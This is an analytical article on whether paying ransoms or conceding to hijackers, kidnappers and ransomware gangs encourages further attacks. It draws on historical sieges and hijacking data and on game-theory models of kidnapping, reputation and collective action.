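# Responding to extortion and ransom demands: whether negotiation or concessions reduce further attacks

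## How the answer to one demand can affect the next attack

Extortion means demanding something by threatening a harm that the threatener would have no reason to inflict without the demand. Kidnappers, hijackers and pirates practise it, as do criminals who use ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays for the key. A ransom is a payment for the return of a person, ship, computer system or data, or for a promise not to publish data the attacker has copied.

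Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recalls that churches in America's Atlantic ports once collected "redemption money" to buy sailors back from the Barbary pirates of North Africa, and that the young United States government paid ransoms both before and after it fought the pirates. When Jenkins began studying hostage cases for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1972, the question was whether a government should save a hostage today if doing so might endanger more people later. Faure (2015), in *Negotiating Hostages with Terrorists*, describes the same conflict for negotiators, who want to free the current hostages and deter future hostage-taking, when paying for the hostages' release may undermine that deterrence.

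A victim who refuses to pay bears the whole loss, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whom the attacker might have targeted next. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) calls this a positive externality, meaning a benefit to people who had no part in the decision. This imbalance is one reason why it is hard to stick to a refusal.

### Threats, trades and talk

A threat and a trade offer can sound alike. A software company that cuts off a customer who stops paying and a gang that locks a hospital's records both demand money for access to data. But the company would withhold its product from a non-payer anyway, and a customer who leaves is no worse off than if the two had never met. The gang has no use for the hospital's records and locked them only to charge for unlocking them. Once the records are locked, paying may look to the hospital like a trade, and even a good one, although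 the gang caused the loss it is offering to reverse.

The difference matters because someone known for refusing threats may receive fewer of them, since there is no point in making a threat that will never earn anything. A reputation for refusing good trades only means losing those trades.

Some cases fall outside the definition even though the attacker issues demands. Jenkins notes that terrorists sometimes demand things they know no government will grant, so that they can kill the hostages and blame the government's stubbornness. These attackers want the killing itself, and no answer to the demand is likely to change what they do.

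Negotiation means communicating with the extorter, whether or not anything is given. A concession means giving the extorter all or part of what he demanded. People often confuse the two, but London police negotiated without granting the hostage-takers' demand in December 1975. Four members of the Provisional IRA, the Irish republican armed group, fled from officers into a flat in Balcombe Street, took the couple who lived there hostage and demanded an aircraft to Ireland. Scotland Yard refused. Detectives talked to the gunmen's leader for days, and used the radio news to let the gang hear that special forces were about to storm the building. On the sixth day the four men surrendered and the couple went free.

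The police had handled a similar siege that autumn, after three gunmen botched a robbery at the Spaghetti House restaurant and shut themselves in a storeroom with the staff. According to *Gunmen surrender* (1975), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, Scotland Yard repeatedly refused them a plane to the West Indies. It did make a small concession by giving them a radio, which helped the police because the men heard on it that their accomplices were under arrest. They gave up the next morning. In Hansard (1976), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the Home Secretary praised the "tried methods of patience and experience" used in the two sieges. The same approach failed to end the siege of the Iranian embassy in London in 1980, and soldiers stormed the building after the gunmen killed a hostage. The gunmen killed two hostages in all and the soldiers rescued 19, according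 to a statement to the Commons by William Whitelaw, then Home Secretary, in Hansard (1980).

In all three sieges the police had the gunmen surrounded and could use time, exhaustion and the fear of an assault as leverage. A kidnapper in an unknown hideout faces none of these pressures. Dolnik (2003), in *Contrasting Dynamics of Crisis Negotiations*, finds that most kidnappings fail to meet five of the FBI's eight conditions for a negotiable hostage incident, including containment and a credible threat of force. Negotiators still settle most kidnappings, but they have little to offer except money, so negotiating tends to mean paying.

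Governments also blur the line between negotiating and conceding. A no-concessions policy is a declared rule of giving hostage-takers nothing, but it can still allow talking to them. When guerrillas in Turkey kidnapped four American airmen in 1971 and demanded $400,000 and the broadcast of a manifesto, Turkey agreed only to broadcast a summary. The US government supported the refusal to pay, but American officials in Ankara kept speaking to the press, partly to reach the kidnappers. Jenkins reports that officials in Washington have argued ever since over whether "no concessions" also means no negotiations, or no communication at all.

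### Whose next attack?

The claim that paying leads to more attacks can be about the victim who paid, similar victims or everyone. The victim who paid may face repeat extortion, which is a new demand from the same attacker or from another who has heard about the payment. Similar victims are those attackers expect to respond in the same way, such as other citizens of the same country or other firms in the same industry. The broadest claim is that paying increases the total number of attacks.

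"The same victim" is ambiguous, because the person seized and the party who pays are often different. In the early 1970s, terrorists in Argentina held a Coca-Cola executive for ransom, and kidnappers seized two more Coca-Cola executives soon afterwards. The attacks hit the same company repeatedly, although each man was a new victim.

Argentina also shows that some of the three claims can be true while others are false. The government there took a hard line from the first terrorist kidnappings, and the guerrillas began kidnapping corporate executives instead of officials. Companies paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Someone who counted only attacks on officials could call the government's refusal a success, even though kidnapping for ransom was thriving. Jenkins calls the effect diversionary rather than deterrent. Displacement is the general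 term for attacks shifting to other victims, places or methods when one target stops being profitable. Deterrence means fewer attacks, because attackers expect to gain too little or lose too much.

### From a payment to a later attack

Most simply, a payment can affect the next attack because attackers who see victims pay will expect that attack to be more profitable. They also learn how much victims will pay. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* predicted in 2017 that criminals would use the extensive data they gather on victims' willingness to pay to gradually find the most profitable price, and would raise their demands towards it.

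A payment also increases a group's capacity to attack. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47 rifles it would buy at the going rate. Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed roughly 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while the Argentine groups could get more than that from one kidnapping. This effect does not depend on what anyone learns from the payment, because even a secret ransom would pay for the next operation. Releasing prisoners can have the same effect, since they may go back to fighting.

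Paying can also mark the payer as a target for further demands. In the early 1790s, pirates from Algiers captured more than a dozen American ships. According to an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks, Congress sent $1 million to free the ships and crews, pirates from Tripoli then demanded a payment too, and the Barbary pirates took another 700 Americans over the next 20 years. The article quotes a historian who concluded that with these powers "no payment was ever final". These events are consistent with the payment having invited more demands, but they don't prove it, because the pirates had also robbed ships that never paid them and might have taken the 700 anyway.

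The demand from Tripoli also illustrates imitation, because the earlier payment had gone to Algiers. News of a large ransom can prompt people who have never demanded one to try. Jenkins describes criminal gangs that took up kidnapping after reports of sensational payments to terrorists, with some posing as terrorists to get larger ransoms.

A concession can also reduce further attacks. Faure, drawing on earlier work with the political scientist I. William Zartman, argues that a state should negotiate with armed groups "not because of terrorist violence, but to end terrorist violence". Talks may reduce a group's aims to something achievable and give it a political way to pursue them. For this to reduce attacks, the group must control the people who would carry them out, and it must continue to prefer peace to a return to violence. If either condition fails, the group has learned that it can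 win concessions by pausing its violence, and it can demand another for the next pause.

Ordinary criminals have a weaker motive of the same kind. Victims pay only if they think they have a chance of getting their files or their relatives back, so a gang that plans to stay in business has some reason to return them once paid. But this gives the gang no reason to leave the victim alone next year, unless the payment also buys a promise not to attack again and future victims can find out whether the gang kept it.

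### The attacker's condition

A simple inequality holds most of these effects together. A profit-minded attacker goes ahead if

pR + B > c + qF

where p is the chance that the victim pays, R is the ransom, B is any other gain from the attack (publicity, for instance), c is the cost of attacking, q is the chance of punishment and F is how heavily the punishment weighs on the attacker. Every term is an expectation formed before the attack. Today's payment counts through what it does to those expectations, and through the money it leaves in the attacker's hands.

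Suppose an attacker wants only money and runs no risk of punishment, so B and qF are both zero. The ransom is $100,000, and an attack costs $10,000 to carry out.

| Chance of payment | Expected ransom | Expected profit | Does the attack go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $80,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| 30% | $30,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 10% | $10,000 | $0 | Break-even |
| 5% | $5,000 | −$5,000 | No |

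A fall in the chance of payment from 80% to 30% cuts the attacker's profit by more than two thirds but does not stop any attacks. This attacker quits only if the chance falls below 10%, which is c divided by R. He may also try to recover the lost profit by demanding more. At a 30% chance of payment, a demand of about $267,000 would restore the old profit of $70,000, provided that the higher demand did not make victims less likely to pay.

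Real attackers have different costs, and c should include what they could have earned by using the same time and skill elsewhere. If an attack costs one of them $40,000 in total, the same fall turns a profit of $40,000 into a loss of $10,000, and he stops. A partial fall in payment therefore drives out the high-cost attackers first, and it should deter expensive crimes more than cheap ones. Dolnik cites a calculation from the 1970s that a $1 million ransom in Italy left the kidnappers only about $250,000 after the costs of abduction and money laundering. If they had to bear all those costs whether or not the family paid, they would have needed a 75% chance of payment to break even. The true figure was lower, because they had laundering costs only if the family paid, but it was probably far above the 10% for the cheap attack in the table.

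The state can make kidnapping unprofitable even when victims pay, because the attacker's expected costs, on the right-hand side of the inequality, can exceed the ransom. According to Dolnik, police catch 95% of kidnappers in the United States and 1% in Colombia. Suppose that being caught is as bad for the attacker as losing $100,000, and keep the other numbers as before. At the Colombian rate, he needs an 11% chance of payment to break even. At the American rate, his expected costs are $105,000, more than the ransom even if payment is certain. This fits Jenkins's observation that American families routinely pay kidnappers, often with the FBI's help, in a country where ransom kidnapping is rare.

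Potential victims can also affect attackers' incentives before any demand arrives. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) models organisations that choose how much to spend on backups, which let a victim restore data without the attacker's key. In the model's numerical examples, if enough organisations invest in backups, together they deter attackers. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) describes an earlier study that used two models of kidnapping, one to work out the ransom an attacker should set and the other to help decide whether victims should act to deter the attack in the first place.

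The term B covers attackers whom refusal may not deter. If publicity is worth $15,000 to the attacker in the table, he goes ahead even when he is sure nobody will pay. Jenkins lists several such gains: attention, standing among rival groups, a human shield against bombing, and a political crisis for an enemy. For a group that wants its prisoners back, however, the prisoners are the ransom, so a government that refuses money but exchanges captives leaves R in place.

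### Why the effect is hard to measure

The inequality depends on beliefs that researchers cannot observe, and the payments that shape those beliefs are often secret. Faure describes European governments that sent ransoms through intermediaries and sometimes hid them in development aid. In 1985 hijackers of an American airliner demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some of them during the negotiations, said the release was unrelated, and released 700 more once the hostages were out. It is unclear how a database should code this case. Some terrorists also believe that genuine rescues and escapes were disguised deals, so the people a government hopes to deter may think it paid even when it refused.

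Some attackers may not know a victim's policy. Others know it but do not believe it, or do not care because they expect a family or an employer to pay whatever the government does. If a study finds that a declared policy had no effect, the reason may be that the attackers never heard of it, and a well-known and credible policy might still have an effect.

Comparisons between payers and refusers have a different flaw, which is that the two groups can differ in more than whether they paid. An organisation with good backups can refuse more easily, and it probably also has better defences against the next intruder. It would suffer fewer later attacks than a payer even if payment had no effect. Attackers also bias the comparison by choosing their targets. Dolnik reports that kidnappers study bank records and tax returns to find victims who can and will pay, so a habit of paying and a history of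 attacks may both come from being rich and poorly guarded. Better evidence would come from a change in payment that the victims did not choose, such as one forced by a new law, at a time when little else was changing.

Many other conditions usually change while a government is making or refusing concessions. Jenkins compares three South American countries in the early 1970s. Brazil made concessions, Uruguay did not, and in Argentina the government refused while companies paid. Kidnappings had declined in all three by the middle of the decade, and he gives most of the credit to the destruction of the groups responsible, by methods he does not endorse. Local disorder can also outweigh the effect of policy. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage, and pointed instead to instability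 in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

The last difficulty is that nobody can count the attacks that deterrence prevented. Terrorist kidnappings of Americans number only about eight a year, so chance variation can easily hide the effect of conceding or refusing. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it, and admits to being "on soft ground". Some of that gap may be real, but some must arise because kidnappings that follow a ransom can be recorded and prevented ones cannot.

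## Game-theory models of paying and refusing

A profit-minded attacker needs some chance of payment for an attack to be worthwhile. Game theorists try to explain where that chance comes from by treating attacker and victim as players who each choose the best move given what the other is likely to do. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

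### Selten's kidnapping game

The German economist Reinhard Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, described a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate his game before extending it. It has six steps:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to go ahead. If he doesn't, the game ends.
2. If he does, he hides the hostage and demands a ransom, D.
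3. The family offers an amount C, somewhere between nothing and D.
4. The kidnapper may kill the hostage because the offer strikes him as too low, even though killing gains him nothing. The chance of this is a(1 − C/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1. An offer of nothing carries the full risk, a, and an offer of the whole demand carries none.
5. If he keeps his head, he chooses between releasing the hostage for C and killing the hostage anyway.
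6. The police catch him with probability q, whatever he did.

| Outcome | Kidnapper gets | Family gets |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| Kidnapper releases the hostage and escapes | C | −C |
| Kidnapper releases the hostage and police catch him | −X | 0 |
| Kidnapper kills the hostage and escapes | −Y | −W |
| Kidnapper kills the hostage and police catch him | −Z | −W |

X, Y, Z and W are all positive, and Z is at least as large as X. W is the loss from the hostage's death, expressed as a sum of money. If the police catch the kidnapper after the hostage is released, the family loses nothing because the police return the ransom. Selten left out the cost of preparing the kidnapping and the family's distress during bargaining.

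Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting from the last step. At step 5, the kidnapper's average payoff is (1 − q)C − qX if he releases the hostage and −(1 − q)Y − qZ if he kills the hostage. Release is always better for him, so a rational kidnapper never kills. The only danger to the hostage is the outburst at step 4, and the family offers money to reduce that danger.

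At step 3 the family weighs the ransom against the risk. It does best to pay in full as long as the demand is no higher than

D* = aW / ((1 + a)(1 − q)).

Above D*, the family's best offer falls as the demand rises. D* is $250,000 if the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing $1 million, a is 25%, and the police catch one kidnapper in five.

| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance that the kidnapper kills |
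|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 0% |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | 0% |
| $300,000 | $175,000 | 10% |
| $350,000 | $100,000 | 18% |
| $400,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| $450,000 | $0 | 25% |

The offers shrink because each extra dollar reduces the risk by a/D, which is smaller when the demand D is larger. A kidnapper who demands more than D* gets less money and is more likely to end up with a dead hostage, which is also worse for him. The kidnapper therefore demands exactly D*, the family pays it, and the hostage goes free.

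In this equilibrium, the family pays only because the kidnapper might kill the hostage, although he never does. He profits from being a little unpredictable. If a were zero, the family would know that he would never act against his own interest, and D* would also be zero.

At step 1 the kidnapper compares all this with staying at home. His expected profit is aW/(1 + a) − qX, so kidnapping is unprofitable when

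qX > aW/(1 + a).

The right-hand side is what the kidnapper expects to keep from the ransom, and it is always less than half of W because a is less than 1. In the example it is $200,000. If capture is as bad for him as losing $500,000, then qX is $100,000 and he makes $100,000 on average. The police would have to catch 40% of kidnappers to reduce his average profit to zero.

In this model, better policing raises ransom demands. If the police caught 40% of kidnappers instead of 20%, the equilibrium demand would rise from $250,000 to about $333,000, because a family that expects to get its money back is willing to pay more. Kidnapping would stop being profitable, but someone who looked only at the size of ransoms would think policing had made things worse.

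Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper kills or releases the hostage. A rational kidnapper still releases the hostage if the police are more likely to catch those who kill, but he might do better to kill if they are more likely to catch those who release. Extra police effort after a murder therefore protects hostages, while extra effort only after a release could endanger them.

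Selten's basic game covers a single kidnapping, so the ransom has no effect on later ones. In his extended version, the number of kidnappings depends on how many profitable opportunities exist and how likely criminals are to notice them. A well-publicised ransom could then lead to more kidnappings by drawing attention to opportunities that already existed.

### Why a pledge to refuse fails

If the family in the example could commit beforehand to offering nothing, and the kidnapper believed it, he would expect to lose more than $100,000 and would not take the hostage. But once he holds the hostage and has demanded $250,000, offering nothing means a 25% chance of a $1 million loss, or $250,000 on average. Paying costs $200,000 on average, because the police recover one ransom in five. The family therefore pays, and a kidnapper who can foresee this ignores any earlier promise to refuse.

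Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan in advance but its maker will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit itself in advance to a "no-negotiation strategy". This is in effect a no-concessions policy, since the outcome depends on whether the government gives in. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the game. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then estimate their chances of seizing hostages and of winning a concession, and attack if they expect to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, or a successful attack with or without a concession.

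When the government pledges to refuse, it does not know whom the terrorists will seize, so it cannot know how much it will lose by refusing. Suppose that giving in always means a loss of 50, while refusing means a loss of 10 if the hostage is an obscure traveller and 90 if the hostages are a class of schoolchildren. The government will then break its pledge only for the children. If the terrorists think that one seizure in five will give them hostages for whom the government would concede, they expect a 20% chance of a concession, however firm the pledge. That would be enough to justify an attack that needs only a 10% chance of payment to break even. They can also improve their odds by targeting schools.

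Sandler and Arce give examples of governments that broke pledges never to negotiate with hostage-takers. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom gunmen seized at Maalot in May 1974. The Reagan administration traded arms in 1985 and 1986 for the release of three Americans.

A government's pledge not to concede deters terrorists only if they believe it, both sides know what each outcome is worth, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and the government spends enough on protection to make seizures fail. Sandler and Arce regard all these assumptions as suspect in practice. Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, explains why: attacks continue against countries that spend vast sums on protection, neither side knows the other's resources, and terrorists often want media attention as well as concessions.

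Some of the assumptions matter more than others. If terrorists believed the government's pledge not to concede and wanted only concessions, they would gain nothing from even a successful abduction, and the government would hardly need guards to deter them. Protection matters because terrorists rarely believe the pledge completely and because some groups want publicity or martyrdom.

The game-theoretic advice never to negotiate holds only under conditions that governments seldom meet. Nax (2008), in *Modeling Hostage-Taking*, points to a conflict between this advice and evidence that the policy is ineffective, but a policy that fails without those conditions does not refute the theory. Without them, though, the theory gives little support to merely announcing a no-negotiation policy.

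Sandler and Arce mention that a government could try to make its pledge binding with a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for leaders who give in. For families, the equivalent is a limit on their ability to pay. *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) finds that such a limit makes kidnapping less frequent but may affect how many hostages die and how long captivity lasts. A limit could lead to deaths because, in Selten's game, the kidnapper is more likely to kill the hostage in an outburst when the family's offer is held below the demand.

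### How much refusal has to achieve

In a simple model, a firm that is attacked loses 40 if it pays and 100 if it refuses. Attackers strike a known payer in half of all years, so a payer loses an average of 0.5 × 40 = 20 a year. If they strike a known refuser with probability r each year, a refuser loses an average of 100r. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if r is below 20%. Because each attack does more damage to a refuser, a reputation for refusing must prevent more than three fifths of the attacks a payer would face to be worthwhile.

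Suppose the policy of refusing works well and r, the refuser's yearly chance of being attacked, is only 10%. The refuser then loses 10 a year on average, half as much as the payer. If an attack comes anyway, the firm can pay 40 or lose 100, so paying saves 60. The policy's past success does not change that saving, because the attack it was meant to prevent has already happened.

Refusing now is justified only by its effect on future attacks. The table assumes that a single payment would permanently mark the firm as a payer, and that if the firm refuses now, it will keep refusing. It shows how many further years the firm needs to recover the 60.

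| Yearly chance of attack on a known refuser | Refuser's average yearly loss | Saving compared with a payer | Years to recover the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| 5% | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 15% | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| 20% | 20 | 0 | Never |

Even if refusing ended all attacks, the firm would need three more years to break even. A firm close to bankruptcy may not survive that long, and a minister who faces an election next spring may not care what happens that far ahead. If the firm can keep its payment secret, paying costs it nothing in later years, so it will want to pay however long it expects to survive.

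### Reputation for refusing

The table is based on the assumption that attackers avoid a victim who has refused before. Another of Selten's games, the chain-store paradox, gives a reason to doubt this. A chain store has branches in many towns, and a rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. It seems obvious that the chain should fight early rivals to scare off later ones. By the same logic, a victim should refuse early extorters, since refusing corresponds to the price war and paying corresponds to sharing the market.

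But when the last rival enters, there is nobody left to deter, so the chain shares the market. The second-last rival knows the chain will share the last town whatever happens, and therefore has nothing to gain from a price war now, so he enters too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first. By this reasoning, a victim who knows how many attackers are still to come will pay every one of them, even if there are a thousand.

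Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that the result is strange because even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next would still be certain that it was about to give in. In their account, this certainty, and so the argument, depends on the assumption that everyone knows exactly what each outcome is worth to everyone else and knows that the others know it too.

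Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt about the chain store's preferences can be enough to deter rivals. In their version, rivals think the chain may be "strong", meaning that it would prefer a price war to sharing the market. In extortion, the strong type is a committed refuser, and the "weak" type is an ordinary victim who would rather pay in any single encounter.

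In their numerical example, an attacker gains 0.5 if the victim pays and loses 0.5 if the victim refuses. In a single encounter, he would stay away only if he thought the victim was more likely to refuse than to pay. With n encounters left, including his own, he stays away if he thinks the chance that the victim is committed to refusing is greater than 0.5^n.

| Encounters left | Chance of a committed refuser needed to deter |
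|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |

Suppose attackers initially think there is a 10% chance that the victim is committed to never paying. With many encounters left, even a victim without that commitment would refuse, because a single payment would reveal that he was not committed. Every later attacker would then strike, and he would lose more than he had saved by paying. The attackers can work this out, so they don't attack.

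Deterrence fails when three encounters are left, because the attacker sees a 10% chance that the victim is a committed refuser, and it would take 12.5% to deter him. He strikes, and an ordinary victim refuses with probability one third. Counting committed refusers, the overall chance of refusal is 40%, low enough to make the attack worthwhile on average. If the victim does refuse, the next attacker raises his estimate from 10% to 25%, because a committed refuser always refuses and an ordinary victim only sometimes does. At 25%, he is indifferent between striking and staying away. An ordinary victim who reaches the last encounter pays. Selten's unravelling still occurs, but only in the last few rounds.

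The kidnapper in Selten's first game benefits from a small chance that he will act against his own interest. An ordinary victim benefits here in a similar way, as long as attackers think it might refuse to pay even when paying would serve it better. If attackers were sure that no hospital would ever let patients die to protect its reputation, hospitals could not build a reputation for refusing.

Milgrom and Roberts found the same pattern with a different kind of uncertainty, in which attackers suspect that the other side may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. A reputation justifies larger sacrifices when the player expects to use it for longer and cares more about the future. If the game has no known last round, the threat to fight deters every attacker in one equilibrium, but Milgrom and Roberts show that there are many others. Nax went further and argued that any equilibrium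 of the single game is possible when a hostage game is repeated without end. Laster objects that the standard theorem behind this claim does not cover players who learn about each other as they play. Either way, an open-ended game allows steady refusal but does not guarantee it.

These models fit extortion imperfectly. Kreps and Wilson assume that a defender gains more from one peaceful round than it loses in a fight. In the firm example, a year without an attack saves 40 compared with paying, while refusing costs an extra 60. Such a victim needs more than one peaceful year to make up for each refusal, and would probably stop defending its reputation sooner than the defender in their model. The models also require later attackers to see what earlier ones got, but many payments are secret.

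Some attackers also have a reputation for toughness to protect. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, a single rival returns repeatedly, and neither side is sure of the other's payoffs. Both may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give up. The same could happen when a gang repeatedly attacks one firm, and a refusal meant to prevent attacks would then bring more of them at first.

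Laster's game has two kinds of hostage-taker. A "kidnapper" strikes only if he expects the government to bargain, and a "killer" always strikes and kills the hostages even if he gets what he demanded. An ordinary government would like to bargain with kidnappers and refuse killers, but it cannot tell which it is facing. A reputation for refusing can deter only kidnappers. Killers will keep striking, and each time the government will have to refuse and the hostages will die. The public may conclude that the policy has failed even if it is deterring every kidnapper.

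### The cost to later victims

A victim can build a reputation only if attackers can tell it apart from other victims, and often they can't. Sandler and Arce describe an earlier model in which terrorists use a government's past concessions to estimate what it will concede next. Similarly, a gang that knows nothing about a particular firm has to estimate what it will pay from the record of firms in general. Each firm's decision to pay or refuse then affects the next attack mainly through that shared record, and the next attack will probably hit a different victim.

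Suppose there are 1,000 firms that look alike to attackers and that, as before, paying costs a firm 40 and refusing costs it 100. Each firm's chance of being attacked in a given year is 50% if they all pay and falls linearly to 5% as fewer of them pay, reaching 5% when none do.

| Share of firms that pay | Yearly chance of attack | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Average loss over all firms |
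|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20 | – | 20 |
| 80% | 41% | 16.4 | 41 | 21.3 |
| 50% | 27.5% | 11 | 27.5 | 19.3 |
| 20% | 14% | 5.6 | 14 | 12.3 |
| 0% | 5% | – | 5 | 5 |

Every firm is far better off if all refuse than if all pay. But payers lose less than refusers in every row where both exist, and one firm in a thousand hardly changes the chance of attack. If all the firms are refusing and one switches to always paying, it saves about 3 a year. The switch raises the chance of attack on every firm by 0.045 of a percentage point, which costs the other 999 firms about 45 a year in total, fifteen times what the payer saves.

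Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by choosing what is worse for all of them together. Sandler and Arce describe a similar one among governments. Some countries have let a terrorist group operate undisturbed on the understanding that its attacks would not harm them. Each country does better with such an arrangement than by retaliating or doing nothing, but the arrangement helps the group and undoes the efforts of the countries fighting it.

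Persuading firms to refuse one at a time can raise losses at first. In the table, the average loss is slightly higher when 80% of firms pay than when all do, because the few refusers suffer heavy losses and attacks have not yet fallen enough to make up for them. The first firm to refuse loses an extra 30 a year and saves the others only about 18 in total. These figures depend on the assumed straight-line fall in attacks, and attackers might respond sooner or later. If they kept attacking at full strength until the payment rate fell to their break-even point, early refusers would bear their losses without helping anyone until enough others had joined them.

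## Airliner hijackings in the United States, 1961 to 1973

A victim's response to a demand can influence other attackers only if they hear about it. Americans considering hijacking an airliner around 1970 could read about earlier hijackings in the newspapers, including the escapes and the sums involved. The wave of hijackings in those years is therefore a good test of whether one offender's success leads others to imitate him.

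### From free flights to ransoms

In May 1961, an armed man forced a National Airlines crew to land in Havana, the first hijacking of an American airliner. Most of the hijackers who followed also wanted to go to Cuba. Flying them there was a concession to their threats against the people on board, even though they asked for no money.

Airlines complied with hijackers as a matter of policy. *Aircraft Hijacking May 1961*, Zwirner's master's thesis at Michigan State University, reproduces Eastern Airlines' March 1968 order telling pilots to "comply with the demands presented" if a gunman threatened a crew member. The order included the length of Havana's jet runway and the airport's radio beacon frequency. Complying was also cheap. According to the American magazine Reason (2016), Cuba charged airlines an average of $7,500 to return a plane, while a gunfight in the air could have killed everyone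 on board.

The table shows attempts to hijack American airliners, using official figures that Zwirner obtained in 1974. A hijacking counts as successful if the hijacker controlled the flight and reached his destination or objective. The last column comes from *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, by the economist William Landes (1978). His count of attempts is slightly lower.

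| Year | Attempts | Successful | Success rate | Share of hijackers bound for Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–67 | 9 | 4 | 44% | – |
| 1968 | 17 | 13 | 76% | – |
| 1969 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 96% |
| 1970 | 26 | 17 | 65% | 73% |
| 1971 | 25 | 11 | 44% | 64% |
| 1972 | 28 | 8 | 29% | 25% |
| 1973 | 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

Landes thinks hijackers lost interest in Cuba as Americans learned how it treated hijackers, partly from those who had come home voluntarily. Cuba also made hijacking a crime in October 1970. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, estimate that, allowing for other changes, hijackings to Cuba then became about a third less frequent. Crews were still willing to fly hijackers to Havana, but hijackers had less reason to go there.

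In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper threatened to blow up a Northwest Orient airliner between Portland and Seattle. He got $200,000, parachuted from the plane on the way to Reno, and escaped. Landes counts seventeen later attempts to collect a ransom and parachute away, with demands averaging more than $300,000. Three of these hijackers died in shootings and the authorities captured the other fourteen, five of them after they had jumped. The eleven who went to prison received an average of 43 years.

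Cooper's $200,000 averages about $11,000 across all eighteen attempts, a poor return for a crime with such severe penalties. The imitators must have overestimated their chances or wanted something besides money. But Landes's count leaves out hijackers who demanded a ransom and a parachute and then took the plane abroad instead of jumping. In November 1972, for example, three men hijacked a Southern Airways jet to Havana and demanded $2 million. Ransom hijackings overall may therefore have succeeded more often than one time in eighteen.

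### Did successful hijackings lead to more?

Holden (1986), in *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking*, examined hijacking attempts in the United States from 1968 to 1972. He separated hijackings for transport from hijackings for extortion (mainly those with demands beyond a flight). He asked whether attempts of each type became more frequent after earlier attempts, and whether the success of those earlier attempts mattered.

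He used what statisticians call a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity* (2012) cites his work as an early example of the method. In a simple version, the rate of attempts at time t is

λ(t) = μ + α Σ g(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the background rate of attempts that would have happened anyway, and the tᵢ are the dates of earlier successes. The function g describes how the effect of a success fades with time, and it is scaled so that α is the average number of extra attempts each success produces. Dugan and colleagues report Holden's estimates:

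| | Transport | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per successful hijacking | 0.75 | 2 |
| Median delay before an extra attempt | 60 days | 44 days |
| Share of all attempts due to earlier successes | 53% | 85% |

Successful hijackings led to more attempts of the same type. Failed attempts and hijackings abroad had no such effect, although American hijackings seemed to encourage hijackings for extortion in other countries.

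On these numbers, the total number of attempts depends heavily on the success rate. If each successful extortion hijacking produced two more attempts, and these made up 85% of the total, then about 43% of attempts must have succeeded. Each attempt therefore led to 0.85 more on average, each of those led to another 0.85, and so on. The sum is 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 attempts for each one that began independently. Halving the success rate would cut this to about 1.7, provided that each success still inspired two attempts.

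Hijackings could also cluster without imitation. In a period of lax security, more people might attempt a hijacking and more of them would succeed, so attempts would tend to follow successes. Holden's finding that failures had no effect does not rule this out, because failures would be less common in such a period.

Dugan and colleagues separately analyzed 826 hijackings around the world between 1947 and 1985. For each attempt, they measured how many of the latest three had succeeded and how close together the three were. The next attempt tended to come sooner after a quick run of successes. The estimate for flights from American airports alone was about the same size but not statistically significant. They also report that attempts in quick succession did not bring the next one sooner when success was ignored, but the coefficient they print seems to have the opposite sign. Their results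 support Holden's finding about success more clearly than his finding that failures had no effect.

It is harder to say whether the imitators responded to success or to publicity. In 1970 a committee of the Air Line Pilots Association called press coverage of hijackings "sensational and disproportionate", and Eastern's safety director complained that reports emphasized glamorous escapes and large ransoms rather than what happened to hijackers afterwards. If successful hijackings got more coverage than failed ones, both explanations predict what Holden found. To separate the two effects, researchers would need cases of successful hijackings that few people heard about, or failed ones as well known as Cooper's escape.

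Success is also different from payment. When a crew flew a gunman to Havana, the concession itself made the hijacking a success. But a ransom hijacker could collect the money and still fail if police arrested him as he landed. Under the official definition, he could also count as successful if he parachuted away and police caught him days later. This may explain why about 43% of Holden's extortion hijackings counted as successes, although only one of Landes's eighteen parachutists escaped for good. Holden's results suggest that people copied hijackers who reached their destination, but do not show how many attempts would have followed if airlines had refused to pay any ransom.

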